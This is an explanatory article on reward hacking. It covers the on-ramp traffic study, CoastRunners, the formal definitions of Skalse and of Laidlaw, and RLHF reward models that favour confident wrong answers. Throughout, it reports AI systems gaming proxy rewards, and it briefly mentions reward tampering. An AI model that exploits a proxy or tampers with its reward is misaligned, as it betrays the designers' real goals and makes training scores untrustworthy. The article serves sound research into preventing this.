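# Reward hacking as a gap between proxy and true reward, and conservative optimisation as a defence

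## What is reward hacking, and what are the proxy and the true reward?

Reward hacking is a failure of AI systems that learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually shifts towards those that earn more. The designers use this reward as a stand-in for what they actually want because they can measure it. Reward hacking happens when the program increases the reward in a way that makes the result worse by the designers' real goals. A simulated motorway junction shows how this happens.

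Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a stretch of motorway that cars join from an on-ramp. A standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars. A learning program set the acceleration of each of the others, based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The aim was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks trained on this reward learned to merge, which slowed the motorway a little. Larger ones learned to stop and stay on the ramp. The motorway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, then never had to brake for a merging car, so average speed rose while the people on the ramp waited indefinitely.

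In an example with invented figures, twenty cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp, each with 1,200 metres to go. If the ramp car merges, all twenty-one drive at 20 metres per second and arrive after a minute, so their journey times total 1,260 seconds. If it stays put, the other twenty drive at 24 metres per second and arrive after 50 seconds. The average speed of all twenty-one cars is then 480/21, or about 22.9 metres per second, which is a seventh higher. But the journey times total 1,000 seconds plus however long the ramp car waits. Once it has waited more than four minutes and twenty seconds, the total exceeds 1,260 seconds and keeps growing. Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow while every car is moving, but it doesn't account for how long a stopped car waits.

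### Reward, policy and return

At each moment the road is in some situation (the technical word is "state", written s) and the program takes an action a, here an acceleration. A reward function R gives a number R(s,a) for that pair. A policy π is a rule, usually a probabilistic one, for choosing an action in each situation. Its return is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

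J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

where E_π means the average over everything that may happen when the system follows π. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

The designers of the junction have two reward functions in play. The proxy reward, written R̃, is the score on which they train the system: average speed. The true reward, R, is the score that would rank behaviour exactly as they want. Laidlaw and colleagues, who took over the junction from Pan's group, define it as the negative of the total commute time, so that shorter journeys score higher. (With a fixed number of cars, total and mean commute time rank policies alike.)

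They also add a base policy, a known and acceptable way of behaving that serves as the starting point for optimisation and the baseline for judging the result. For the junction, this is a network that imitates the Intelligent Driver Model, a common approximation of how people drive. Under the true reward, the base policy scored −2,280, while the policy trained on average speed alone scored −57,380, about twenty-five times worse. A third policy, trained directly on commute time, scored −930, so the learner was well able to learn good driving. (The figures for the trained policies are medians over five training runs.) The designers would have done far better to keep the human-like drivers than to optimise the proxy in full. Formal definitions differ on how large a drop should count as hacking and where to measure it from.

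One more object does a great deal of work in the theory. A policy spends much of its time in some situations and almost none in others, and its occupancy measure, μ_π, records this: μ_π(s,a) is the discounted share of time during which the system is in situation s and takes action a. The shares add up to 1. To find the return, one could go through the drive moment by moment and add up the rewards. But all moments with the same situation and action earn the same reward, so one may as well group them, multiply each pair's reward by its share of the time, and add up the products:

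J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s,a) · R(s,a) = E_{μ_π}[R(s,a)]

The return is therefore the average reward under the occupancy measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the same identity with raw discounted visit counts instead of shares. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function, and a state-action pair that a policy never visits contributes nothing to its return, however wrong the proxy's reward for that pair is. Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so a designer who checks average speed against their driving will find it a good measure and won't see how it rewards a parked car.

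### Correlation and divergence

Three statistical terms recur in the study of this problem. A simplified version of the junction, again with invented numbers, illustrates all three. Suppose only three things can happen on the ramp.

| On the ramp | Proxy reward (speed) | True reward (journey time) | Share of time, base policy | Share of time, hacking policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car merges smoothly | 2 | −1 | 50% | 25% |
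| Car merges slowly | 1 | −2 | 49% | 25% |
| Car stands still | 3 | −5 | 1% | 50% |

The hacking policy raises the proxy return from 1.52 to 2.25 and lowers the true return from −1.53 to −3.25, with both returns calculated as above.

Correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is calculated by multiplying the two quantities' deviations from their own averages, averaging the products and dividing by both standard deviations. With the base policy's shares as weights, the two rewards in the table have a correlation of 0.62, because smooth merging scores better than slow merging on both rewards and merging takes up 99% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy that correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour a correlated proxy. If the same three rows are weighted by the hacking policy's shares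 instead, the rewards stay the same but their correlation becomes −0.80.

A correlation between proxy and true reward means little without knowing whose behaviour it was measured on. This probably explains an apparent conflict in the evidence about the junction. Laidlaw and colleagues found that speed and commute time agree well on human-like driving. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation on agents they had trained and found it negative for this proxy, the only negative case among the environments they tested. In most of their other settings the correlation was strongly positive, yet some of those proxies still led to hacking.

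The other two terms measure how far one distribution is from another, here how far a policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. Both start from the ratio of the new share to the old one. For standing still that ratio is 50 (50% against 1%), and for each kind of merging it is about a half. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, taken with the new policy's shares as weights:

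0.5 · ln 50 + 0.25 · ln 0.50 + 0.25 · ln 0.51 ≈ 1.6

It is zero when the two distributions coincide. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1:

0.5 · 50 + 0.25 · 0.50 + 0.25 · 0.51 − 1 ≈ 24

The absolute sizes of the two divergences are not comparable, but the chi-squared divergence grows much faster as the hacking behaviour becomes rarer under the base policy. If drivers under the base policy stood still one time in ten thousand instead of one time in a hundred, and the hacking policy still parked half the time, the KL divergence would rise from 1.6 to 3.9 and the chi-squared divergence from 24 to roughly 2,500.

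### Origins

The idea is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Skalse and colleagues cite universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings.

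David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the regressional kind, the measure differs from the goal by some error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for the error. In the extremal kind, the relation between measure and goal changes at extreme values. The parked car fits this kind best. In the causal kind, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the measure does nothing for the goal. In the adversarial kind, an opponent games the measure on purpose. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the effect is robust across a wide range of environments.

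Two 2016 publications are the usual historical references for reward hacking in AI. The systems they discuss are out of date, but their reasoning still applies. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed reward hacking among five practical research problems and illustrated it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up can make messes to clean. The paper also used the robot to illustrate Goodhart's law. Using more bleach ordinarily means that the robot has cleaned more, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it may simply pour it down the drain. This is the causal kind of Goodhart's law in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. The paper also raised the concern that an agent might interfere with whatever produces its reward, such as the sensor that counts the score in a board game.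 Researchers now call this reward tampering, and Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

The second example is a real program, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player scores by hitting targets along the course and gets no direct credit for progress. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Clark and Amodei explained that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want, so they use "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

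DeepMind (2020) later explained the same case in terms of reward shaping, which means rewarding a learner for intermediate steps as well as for the final result. Shaping speeds up learning, but it can also change which policy is best. Here the rewards for hitting targets made circling in the lagoon score higher than winning, so more training would not have corrected the boat's behaviour.

Despite many anecdotes about reward hacking, systematic study came late. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed work specifically on reward hacking before that of Pan and colleagues.

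### Two failures that look similar

A policy that gets bad results may lack skill rather than be hacking its reward. A car that stalls halfway up the ramp because its training ended too soon also holds people up, but it earns little proxy reward, and more training would probably help. At the junction, the larger networks were the ones that parked, and parking raised their proxy reward. Amodei and colleagues distinguish the two problems by imagining perfect learning with infinite data. A wrong objective would still lead to harm under those conditions, whereas accidents under a correct objective come from poor training data or a model too weak for the task.

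Reward hacking is also confused with goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trains on a good reward but learns a goal that only coincided with it during training. For example, a cleaning robot rightly rewarded for putting litter in bins may learn to take litter to red things if all the bins in its training offices were red. In an office with a red sofa, it would then put litter on the sofa, and the training reward, if computed there, would be low.

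A rough check is therefore to work out what training reward the bad behaviour would earn. A high reward means that the reward is at fault and the case is hacking, while a low one means that the fault is in the learning. This check gives the right answer for the boat and the parked car. It also applies to a less obvious case from Pan and colleagues, who rewarded a program for keeping the plane in the Atari game Riverraid alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. That earned a high reward, so it was hacking, even though the designers' error was in the simulator's code rather than in their choice of what to reward. Where the reward is itself a trained network, producing nonsense that scores highly is also hacking, though the underlying cause is that the reward network generalised badly.

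### In what sense the true reward is unknown

The true reward is unknown in the sense that designers have no way to calculate it for every situation and action while training runs. They still have some idea of what they want, and anyone who looked at the blocked ramp would see that something had gone wrong. But training needs a great many reward values. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, trained their traffic policies for 250 rounds of 40,000 samples each, or ten million samples in all.

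Amodei and colleagues describe the difficulty as the time and effort needed to measure the true reward. For an office-cleaning task, the true reward would be how happy the user is after spending a few hours inspecting the office in detail. Nobody can do that for each training example, so designers use proxies, such as whether the user seems happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. Pan and colleagues point out that in some applications, such as traffic control or epidemic policy, the true reward may be available only sporadically or never.

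Experiments get round this by using a simulator, where commute time is easy to compute. The researchers act as if they couldn't measure it during training, then use it afterwards to grade the result. Only that measurement lets them put a figure like −57,380 on the damage. A city that ran the same policy on a real junction would have excellent speed statistics and some complaints, but no measure of the damage.

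In an experiment, the "true reward" is whatever score the experimenters have agreed to treat as true. Pan and colleagues included both commute time and smooth acceleration among the aims of their traffic task, while Laidlaw and colleagues describe the true reward in theirs as commute time alone. Neither definition covers everything that matters about road traffic. In a further test, on a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model (a network trained to predict human judgements) as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In their other environments, they had trained a policy on the true reward to see how good a result was possible. They did not do this for the language model because they had found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack the large reward model too.

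## When does optimising a proxy count as hacking it?

Proving that a method prevents reward hacking requires a definition of reward hacking. Laidlaw, in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a short talk about the paper written with Singhal and Dragan, remarked that "you kind of know it when you see it", which is good enough for the parked car. A proof needs more, and the loose description that optimising the proxy makes the true result worse leaves two questions open.

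A definition of reward hacking has to settle what counts as a proxy and how bad the result must be. Suppose a designer trained the cars at the junction on the true reward with its sign reversed, so that longer journeys scored higher. Optimising this reward would certainly make the result worse, but it would be odd to say that the cars had hacked it, because it was never a sensible stand-in for short journeys. A definition must also allow for small shortfalls, which are normal because hardly any proxy leads to exactly the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a language model that produces mediocre answers after training, rather than the more familiar nonsense. They would not necessarily call this reward hacking, so they want a definition to include a threshold for the true reward.

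### Unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition, which compares policies in pairs. A proxy R̃ and a true reward R are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π′, R̃) > J(π, R̃) and J(π′, R) < J(π, R)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set of policies under consideration contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its return can never reduce the true return. Skalse and colleagues deliberately made no assumption about which policies training will pass through, because reinforcement learning with neural networks often settles on a mediocre policy and then jumps to quite different behaviour when the optimisation improves.

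Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and its return is the sum of their values. Suppose the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but the designer gives every room a proxy value of 1 for simplicity. The proxy return is then the number of rooms cleaned. The best single room is truly worth 2, the worst pair is worth 2.5, and all three are worth 4.5, so a policy with a higher proxy return always has a higher true return too.

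Now suppose the kitchen's true value is 3. The attic and bedroom together have a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2.5, while the kitchen alone has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 3. A robot that switches from the kitchen to the other two rooms increases its proxy return but lowers its true return. The proxy is now hackable, although only the kitchen's true value has changed.

A proxy that leaves out a room may or may not be hackable. If all three rooms are truly worth 1 and the proxy omits only the kitchen, the proxy and true reward are still an unhackable pair. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. Roughly, omissions are safe if the total true value of everything left out is no greater than that of any single thing left in. A designer would have to know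 the true values fairly well to apply this rule.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

So far the robot has had only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. If it can also act at random, the proxy and the true reward can conflict even in the version where they previously didn't, with true values of 1, 1.5 and 2. One robot cleans only the kitchen every day, for a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. Another cleans the whole house on two days in five, chosen at random, and does nothing on the rest. Its proxy return is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and its true return is 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8, so it does better than the first robot on the proxy but worse on the true reward.

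Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy can almost always be hacked. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same return under it, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.) A trivial proxy is useless for training, and an equivalent one would be as good as the true reward. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions but almost nothing about how the environment works.

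This holds because return is linear, and the proof is easiest to follow for policies that can remember what they did earlier. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Some policy must then be best under both, since otherwise switching from the best policy for one to the best policy for the other would raise one return and lower the other. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both. A third policy can toss a weighted coin once at the start, then follow the shared best policy with probability λ and the shared worst with probability 1 − λ. Its return is the weighted average of their returns, so it lies a fraction λ of the way from worst to best under both rewards.

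The mixtures therefore provide a scale for measuring every other policy. Suppose a policy has the same true return as the 0.5 mixture and the same proxy return as the 0.7 mixture. The 0.6 mixture then has a higher true return than this policy but a lower proxy return, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy is unhackable, every policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, so the two rankings are identical. For the robot, cleaning everything is best and cleaning nothing is worst. Cleaning only the kitchen is at 2/4.5, or 0.44, on the true reward's scale and at 1/3 on the proxy's. Working two days in five is at 0.4 on both, so it has a lower true return than cleaning only the kitchen but a higher proxy return.

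Many learning systems choose each action from the current situation alone. In a corridor, such a policy can go left or right with equal probability at every step, but it cannot toss a coin once and keep to the chosen direction. The theorem holds for these policies too, but the proof has to use the occupancy measure. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so it rises fastest in the same direction everywhere. If that direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, then from any point some step raises one return and lowers the other. The occupancy measures of policies that give every action some probability fill a region with room to step in every direction, so there are always two policies where one has the higher proxy return and the other has the higher true return.

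*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives another proof, which compares the directions in which small changes to a policy raise each return. This proof does not require the return to be linear in the thing that is wrong, so the paper also applies it to agents that plan with a learned model of the world. It finds that an imperfect model leads to the same kind of reversal.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when we exclude bad or erratic policies, which a decent learning algorithm might never produce. It holds among policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, and among policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation. This is because each set still contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

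With a finite list of policies, by contrast, any true reward and almost any list allow a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent. One can construct it by gradually changing the true reward's values towards ones that would reverse the ranking. Before any two policies swap places they must tie, and one can stop there because a tie is not a conflict. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small oversight in this result, which fails if the occupancy measures of all the listed policies lie on one straight line. For instance, if the policies differ only in how often the robot cleans the kitchen (on none, half or all of the days), every reward must rank them in that order, in reverse or as equals, so the first tie makes all of them tie and the proxy is trivial.

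The result for finite sets of policies helps little in practice. It guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but not that the designer's proxy is one, and the construction starts from the true reward, which nobody has. A neural network also adjusts its action probabilities gradually during training, so the policies it can reach are not a small finite set.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however unlikely training is to find either policy. A robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change, which would be excellent by the true reward and worth nothing on the proxy. That possibility helps to make the robot's reward hackable, but it is not a concern. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Because unhackable proxies are so rare,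 they conclude that preventing hacking requires restricting the policies or limiting the optimisation.

### Limits on the size of the error

An obvious way to relax the definition is to ignore small reversals. Skalse and colleagues suggested counting a pair of policies only if their true returns differ by more than some tolerance ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out a similar idea for agents that plan with a learned model. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most δ. Then, for any ε larger than δ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the model cannot rate one policy more than ε above another that is in fact more than ε better. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.1, and the highest possible return is 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit rises to 10 and the highest possible return to 100, because the errors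 have longer to accumulate.

The counterpart for rewards is to assume that the proxy is never far from the true reward, so that |R̃(s,a) − R(s,a)| ≤ c for every situation and action. Laidlaw and colleagues mention this assumption, which comes from earlier work on decision-making under uncertainty. If it held, each policy's proxy return and true return would also differ by at most c, since a return is an average reward. Any change of policy that raised the proxy return could lower the true return by at most 2c, because the old policy's true return may be up to c above its proxy return and the new policy's may be up to c below.

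The guarantee can be useless because c has to cover the worst case. In the simplified junction, the proxy and true rewards were 2 and −1 for merging smoothly, 1 and −2 for merging slowly, and 3 and −5 for standing still. Subtracting 5.5 from every proxy reward keeps their ranking the same and brings them as close as possible to the true rewards. The proxy is then 2.5 too low for both kinds of merging and 2.5 too high for standing still, so c = 2.5 and the true return can fall by at most 5. But it could never fall by more than 4, from −1 to −5, so the guarantee rules nothing out. If standing still had a true reward of −50, c would be 25.

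Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is typical, because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some situations. The parked car is one example. A value of c large enough to cover it is too large to be useful to the designer, and any smaller value is false.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also compares the two rewards point by point, and defines reward hacking as occurring whenever the proxy reward is much higher than the true reward for some situation and action. This definition is too broad. Average speed would count as hacked even if every car drove normally, because it is possible to park on the ramp. Adding 100 to every proxy value would also produce "hacking" everywhere, even though no decision would change. The paper measures misalignment by averaging the absolute gap between the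 rewards over the situations and actions that a policy actually visits. This measure fixes the first problem but not the second.

### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the way designers come up with proxies. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as people driving to work, and picks a score that tracks the goal for that behaviour. If the proxy is a reward model, the ordinary behaviour is whatever the human judges were shown. The base policy stands for this behaviour, and the definition admits only correlated proxies, for which

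r = E_{μ_base}[ (R̃(s,a) − J(π_base, R̃))/σ_R̃ · (R(s,a) − J(π_base, R))/σ_R ] > 0

The average is over the base policy's occupancy measure, and the two σ's are the standard deviations of the rewards under it. The definition excludes the reversed true reward, which has r = −1. It also excludes a constant reward, whose correlation is undefined because its standard deviation is zero. The formula leaves out situations that the base policy never visits, so the proxy may be wrong there by any amount, which a bound on the error would not allow.

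The base policy's true return is also the threshold for reward hacking, which occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy, J(π, R) < J(π_base, R). The proxy is hackable if this is true of a policy with the highest possible proxy return. The threshold makes practical sense because if a policy falls below it, the designers might as well have kept the base policy. The simplified junction meets both conditions.

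*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues, and the cleaning robot example shows why. If the three rooms have true values of 1, 1.5 and 3 and proxy values of 1 each, the robot that maximises the proxy cleans the whole house, which is also the best policy under the true reward. The proxy is therefore not hackable under the newer definition, whatever the base policy. A half-trained robot might stop cleaning the kitchen and clean the two less valuable rooms instead, but further training would correct this.

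Laidlaw and colleagues used five settings to test whether the definition matches what people already call reward hacking. The settings were the junction, a simulated epidemic in which the policy sets the level of lockdown, a simulator of diabetes patients in which it doses insulin, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model is trained against a reward model. They chose a suitable base policy for each setting, and the proxy correlated positively with the true reward in all five. When they then trained a policy on the proxy alone, the correlation broke down on the new policy's behaviour in every setting, and the true return fell well below that of the base policy.

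| Setting | Fault in the proxy | True return, base policy | True return, policy trained on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Ignores how long a stopped car waits | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Epidemic | Leaves out the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin | Puts saving money on insulin first | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Language model | Smaller, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
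| Tomato grid | Pays the robot to stand in a sprinkler, from where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

The returns are medians over five training runs, and each row has its own scale. The pattern is consistent, but researchers already regarded these settings as examples of reward hacking. The epidemic and insulin simulators, like the junction, came from Pan and colleagues' study of the subject. The experiment therefore shows that the definition covers the known cases, but it is weaker evidence that the definition excludes harmless ones. The language-model result only compares one imperfect judge with another.

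### How much depends on the base policy

The same policy can count as hacking or as an improvement, depending on the base policy. Suppose the cleaning robot's battery lasts for either the kitchen, with a true value of 3, or the two smaller rooms, with true values of 1 and 1.5 as before. The robot that maximises the proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom every day, for a true return of 2.5. If the base policy cleaned the kitchen nine days in ten and rested on the tenth, its true return was 2.7, so the new policy is hacking the proxy. If the base policy cleaned the kitchen only eight days in ten, its true return was 2.4, so the new policy is an improvement. The proxy and the true reward correlate perfectly under both base policies, so the correlation can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

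With the lazier base policy, the threshold also misses behaviour that looks very much like exploitation. The robot neglects the most valuable room because the proxy undervalues it, but it still beats the base policy and so does not count as hacking. In the epidemic setting, a policy trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65, against −12.26 for the base policy. A policy could exploit the proxy heavily and score between those two figures without meeting the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues accept this because they set out to separate real failures from ordinary shortfalls.

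*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. If a bad answer gets a higher proxy reward than the best answer, training can end in reward hacking. If the bad answer's reward is above the model's current average but below the best answer's, training may stall near the bad answer and improve more slowly. The paper classes the second case as a harmful error distinct from reward hacking. That seems reasonable, although a developer who sees only the finished model may struggle to tell a stalled policy from mild hacking.

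Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to the base policy from another side. It is a free choice, and if it happens to be very good, a policy can fall below it and still do more good than harm. A single threshold also gives no scale, so a policy that is barely worse than the base policy gets the same label as a disastrous one. They propose two fixed points instead. The baseline value, V∅, is the true return if nobody deploys the system at all. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the true return of a course of events unrelated to what people want, which they define formally as one drawn from the simplest distribution that is independent of the true reward. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

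V ≤ V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥)

They illustrate the orthogonal value with a city that a player has built in the computer game Minecraft. Filling the world with random blocks would destroy the city but would almost never produce the buildings the player most detests. They mean a loss like this, in which the accumulated benefits disappear but nobody is trying to bring about the worst case. In a smaller example where they could calculate both values, the baseline was about 7.8 and the orthogonal value was 0, so a return of 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree one half.

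At the junction, the two approaches nearly agree on where harm begins, because people would drive all the cars without the learning program, and the base policy imitates people. The approaches differ for a chatbot, because training can make a model worse than its base policy but still more useful than no chatbot. The scale of Marklund and colleagues is better for judging how serious an outcome is. But their definition does not mention a proxy, so a system that wrecks the city through incompetence gets the same score as one that wrecks it by maximising a bad reward. The definition also requires a probability distribution over what the designers might want, which is no easier to obtain than a good base policy.

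Even with an agreed base policy, nobody can calculate the correlation r from the proxy alone, because the formula includes the true reward. The definition only requires r to be above zero, but the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues build on it depends on how large r is. Designers can estimate r by having people judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour, which takes far less work than judging every step of training. If a reward model accurately predicts new judgements of the same kind of behaviour, that is evidence that r is high.

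Such estimates can miss rare behaviour. Cars in the simplified junction stand still 1% of the time under the base policy, so a random sample of 50 moments has a 60% chance of containing no stationary car. Speed and journey time correlate perfectly in a sample that contains only the two kinds of merging, so the estimated correlation would be 1 instead of 0.62. The hacking policy later exploits the stationary cases that the sample missed.

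## Why is it hard to make the proxy match the true reward?

Almost every proxy can be hacked unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and such a proxy is hard to build. Designers can write a reward by hand, train a network to predict human judgements, or have a program check the results. All three methods leave gaps between the proxy and the true reward, and more effort closes only some of them.

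### Rewards written by hand

Suppose the designers of a self-driving car want short journeys, a comfortable ride and obedience to traffic law. They might subtract 1 point for every minute of travel, half a point for every hard stop and w points for every illegal manoeuvre. Leaving comfort aside, the car will then break the law whenever an illegal manoeuvre saves more than w minutes.

Now a delivery van blocks the lane, and the car can pass only by crossing a solid white line. On a straight, empty street, the designers would want the car to go round the van rather than wait five minutes, so w must be below 5. Just before a blind bend, they would want it to wait even if that took ten minutes, so w must be above 10. No value of w meets both conditions, because the reward penalises both crossings equally, although the second could kill someone. The designers can add a term for visibility, and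 later others for cyclists, ambulances and rain, but each new term needs a weight that gives sensible results alongside all the others, including in situations nobody has thought of.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified when the policy an agent finds for it does not meet the user's expectations. According to the paper, people write such rewards because they have mistaken beliefs about the agent and a limited ability to work out what follows from a reward. Either problem could explain the parked car at the motorway junction. One designer might assume that a car on a ramp will always try to merge. Another might know that the car can stop, but not work out that stopping it would let the other cars drive faster. The paper also allows for cases where no single reward would meet the person's expectations under both the person's model of the world and the agent's.

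Pan and colleagues sort the errors in hand-written rewards into three types. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right goals but weights them wrongly. For example, a traffic system might need to keep journeys short and limit acceleration to reduce carbon emissions. If the proxy penalises acceleration too little, emissions will be too high. In ontological misspecification, the proxy uses the wrong quantity to measure a concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. In a scope error, the proxy covers too small an area or too short a period. A city that finds it too expensive to monitor speed on every road might monitor only the highways, and so push congestion onto local streets.

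The error in the van problem is ontological, because "number of illegal manoeuvres" is the wrong quantity for measuring the danger that the designers care about. It looks like misweighting at first, but no change of weight solves it.

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty proxies, mainly by training networks of different sizes on each and checking whether the larger networks got a lower true reward.

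| Type of error | Proxies tested | Proxies for which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 |

Wrong concepts did more harm than wrong weights. This makes sense because a proxy with the wrong weights still gives some credit for everything that matters. But there were only nine cases, and the researchers constructed the errors themselves. Whether a proxy appears harmless can also depend on the test. In Riverraid, a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky flying caused no drop in true reward as the networks grew, but when the researchers trained an agent for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

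Pan and colleagues give recommender systems as a real-world example. Engineers may want to improve users' well-being, but this is hard to measure, so they use clicks or viewing time instead. According to earlier research cited in the paper, this led YouTube to overemphasise viewing time and harm user satisfaction.

The difficulty is more basic in the insulin simulator, because people can disagree about which reward is the true one. Pan and colleagues used a medical measure of the risk from abnormal blood sugar as the proxy. Their true reward was the expected cost of treatment, because a poorer patient may prefer the cheapest plan to the safest. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin, and the total cost went up. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Laidlaw and colleagues later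 used the same simulator but treated health as the true reward and saving money as the proxy's fault. Both choices are defensible, so designers have to decide whose wishes the system should serve before they can check a proxy.

### Rewards learned from human judgements

People can often recognise good behaviour even when they cannot write down a good reward. To train a reward model, designers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, and the model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Nobody has to choose weights, but the model learns what the judges approve of, which may differ from what is good, and it learns only from the answers they saw.

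Suppose judges approve of 75% of correct answers that admit some doubt, but 80% of wrong answers written confidently, because confident prose makes mistakes harder for them to spot. A reward model that predicted approval perfectly would then score the confident wrong answers above the cautious correct ones. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would make the predictions more precise without changing this ranking.

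*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) puts the problem into a formula:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here r is the learned reward, q is the probability that the answer is really acceptable, and s is a spurious feature that the judges happened to reward, such as a confident tone. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. In the paper's example, RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. An example with invented figures and α = 0.5 shows how this can happen.

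| Answer | Share before training | q | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, plainly written | 60% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Poor, plainly written | 38% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Middling, very confident | 2% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 |

Before training, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.85 with true acceptability, because confident answers are rare and the reward ranks the two kinds of plain answer correctly. About 60% of the model's answers are acceptable at this point. If training then makes the model answer confidently every time, the share falls to 40%.

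Even judges who never make a mistake don't solve the problem, because a reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about rare answers. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let D(x) be the share of answer x in the data. The average error of the reward model is

ε = Σ D(x) · |R̃(x) − R(x)|

No single term in this sum can exceed ε, so the error on answer x is at most ε/D(x). This limit is very loose for a rare answer. If x makes up 1% of the data, an average error of 0.01 allows an error of 1 on x. The reward model might give x a score of 1 when x's true reward is 0, and score every other answer correctly. If the best other answer has a true reward of 0.95, full optimisation of the proxy produces x every time. The regret, which is the gap between the best possible true return and the one achieved, is then 0.95, although the average error is only 0.01.

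The average error weights each answer by how often it occurs in the data, while the return weights it by how often the trained policy produces it. Training changes only how often the policy produces each answer, so an error that hardly mattered while x was rare matters a great deal once the policy produces x all the time. This is different from overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. In this example, a fresh test set from the same source would also give an average error of about 0.01.

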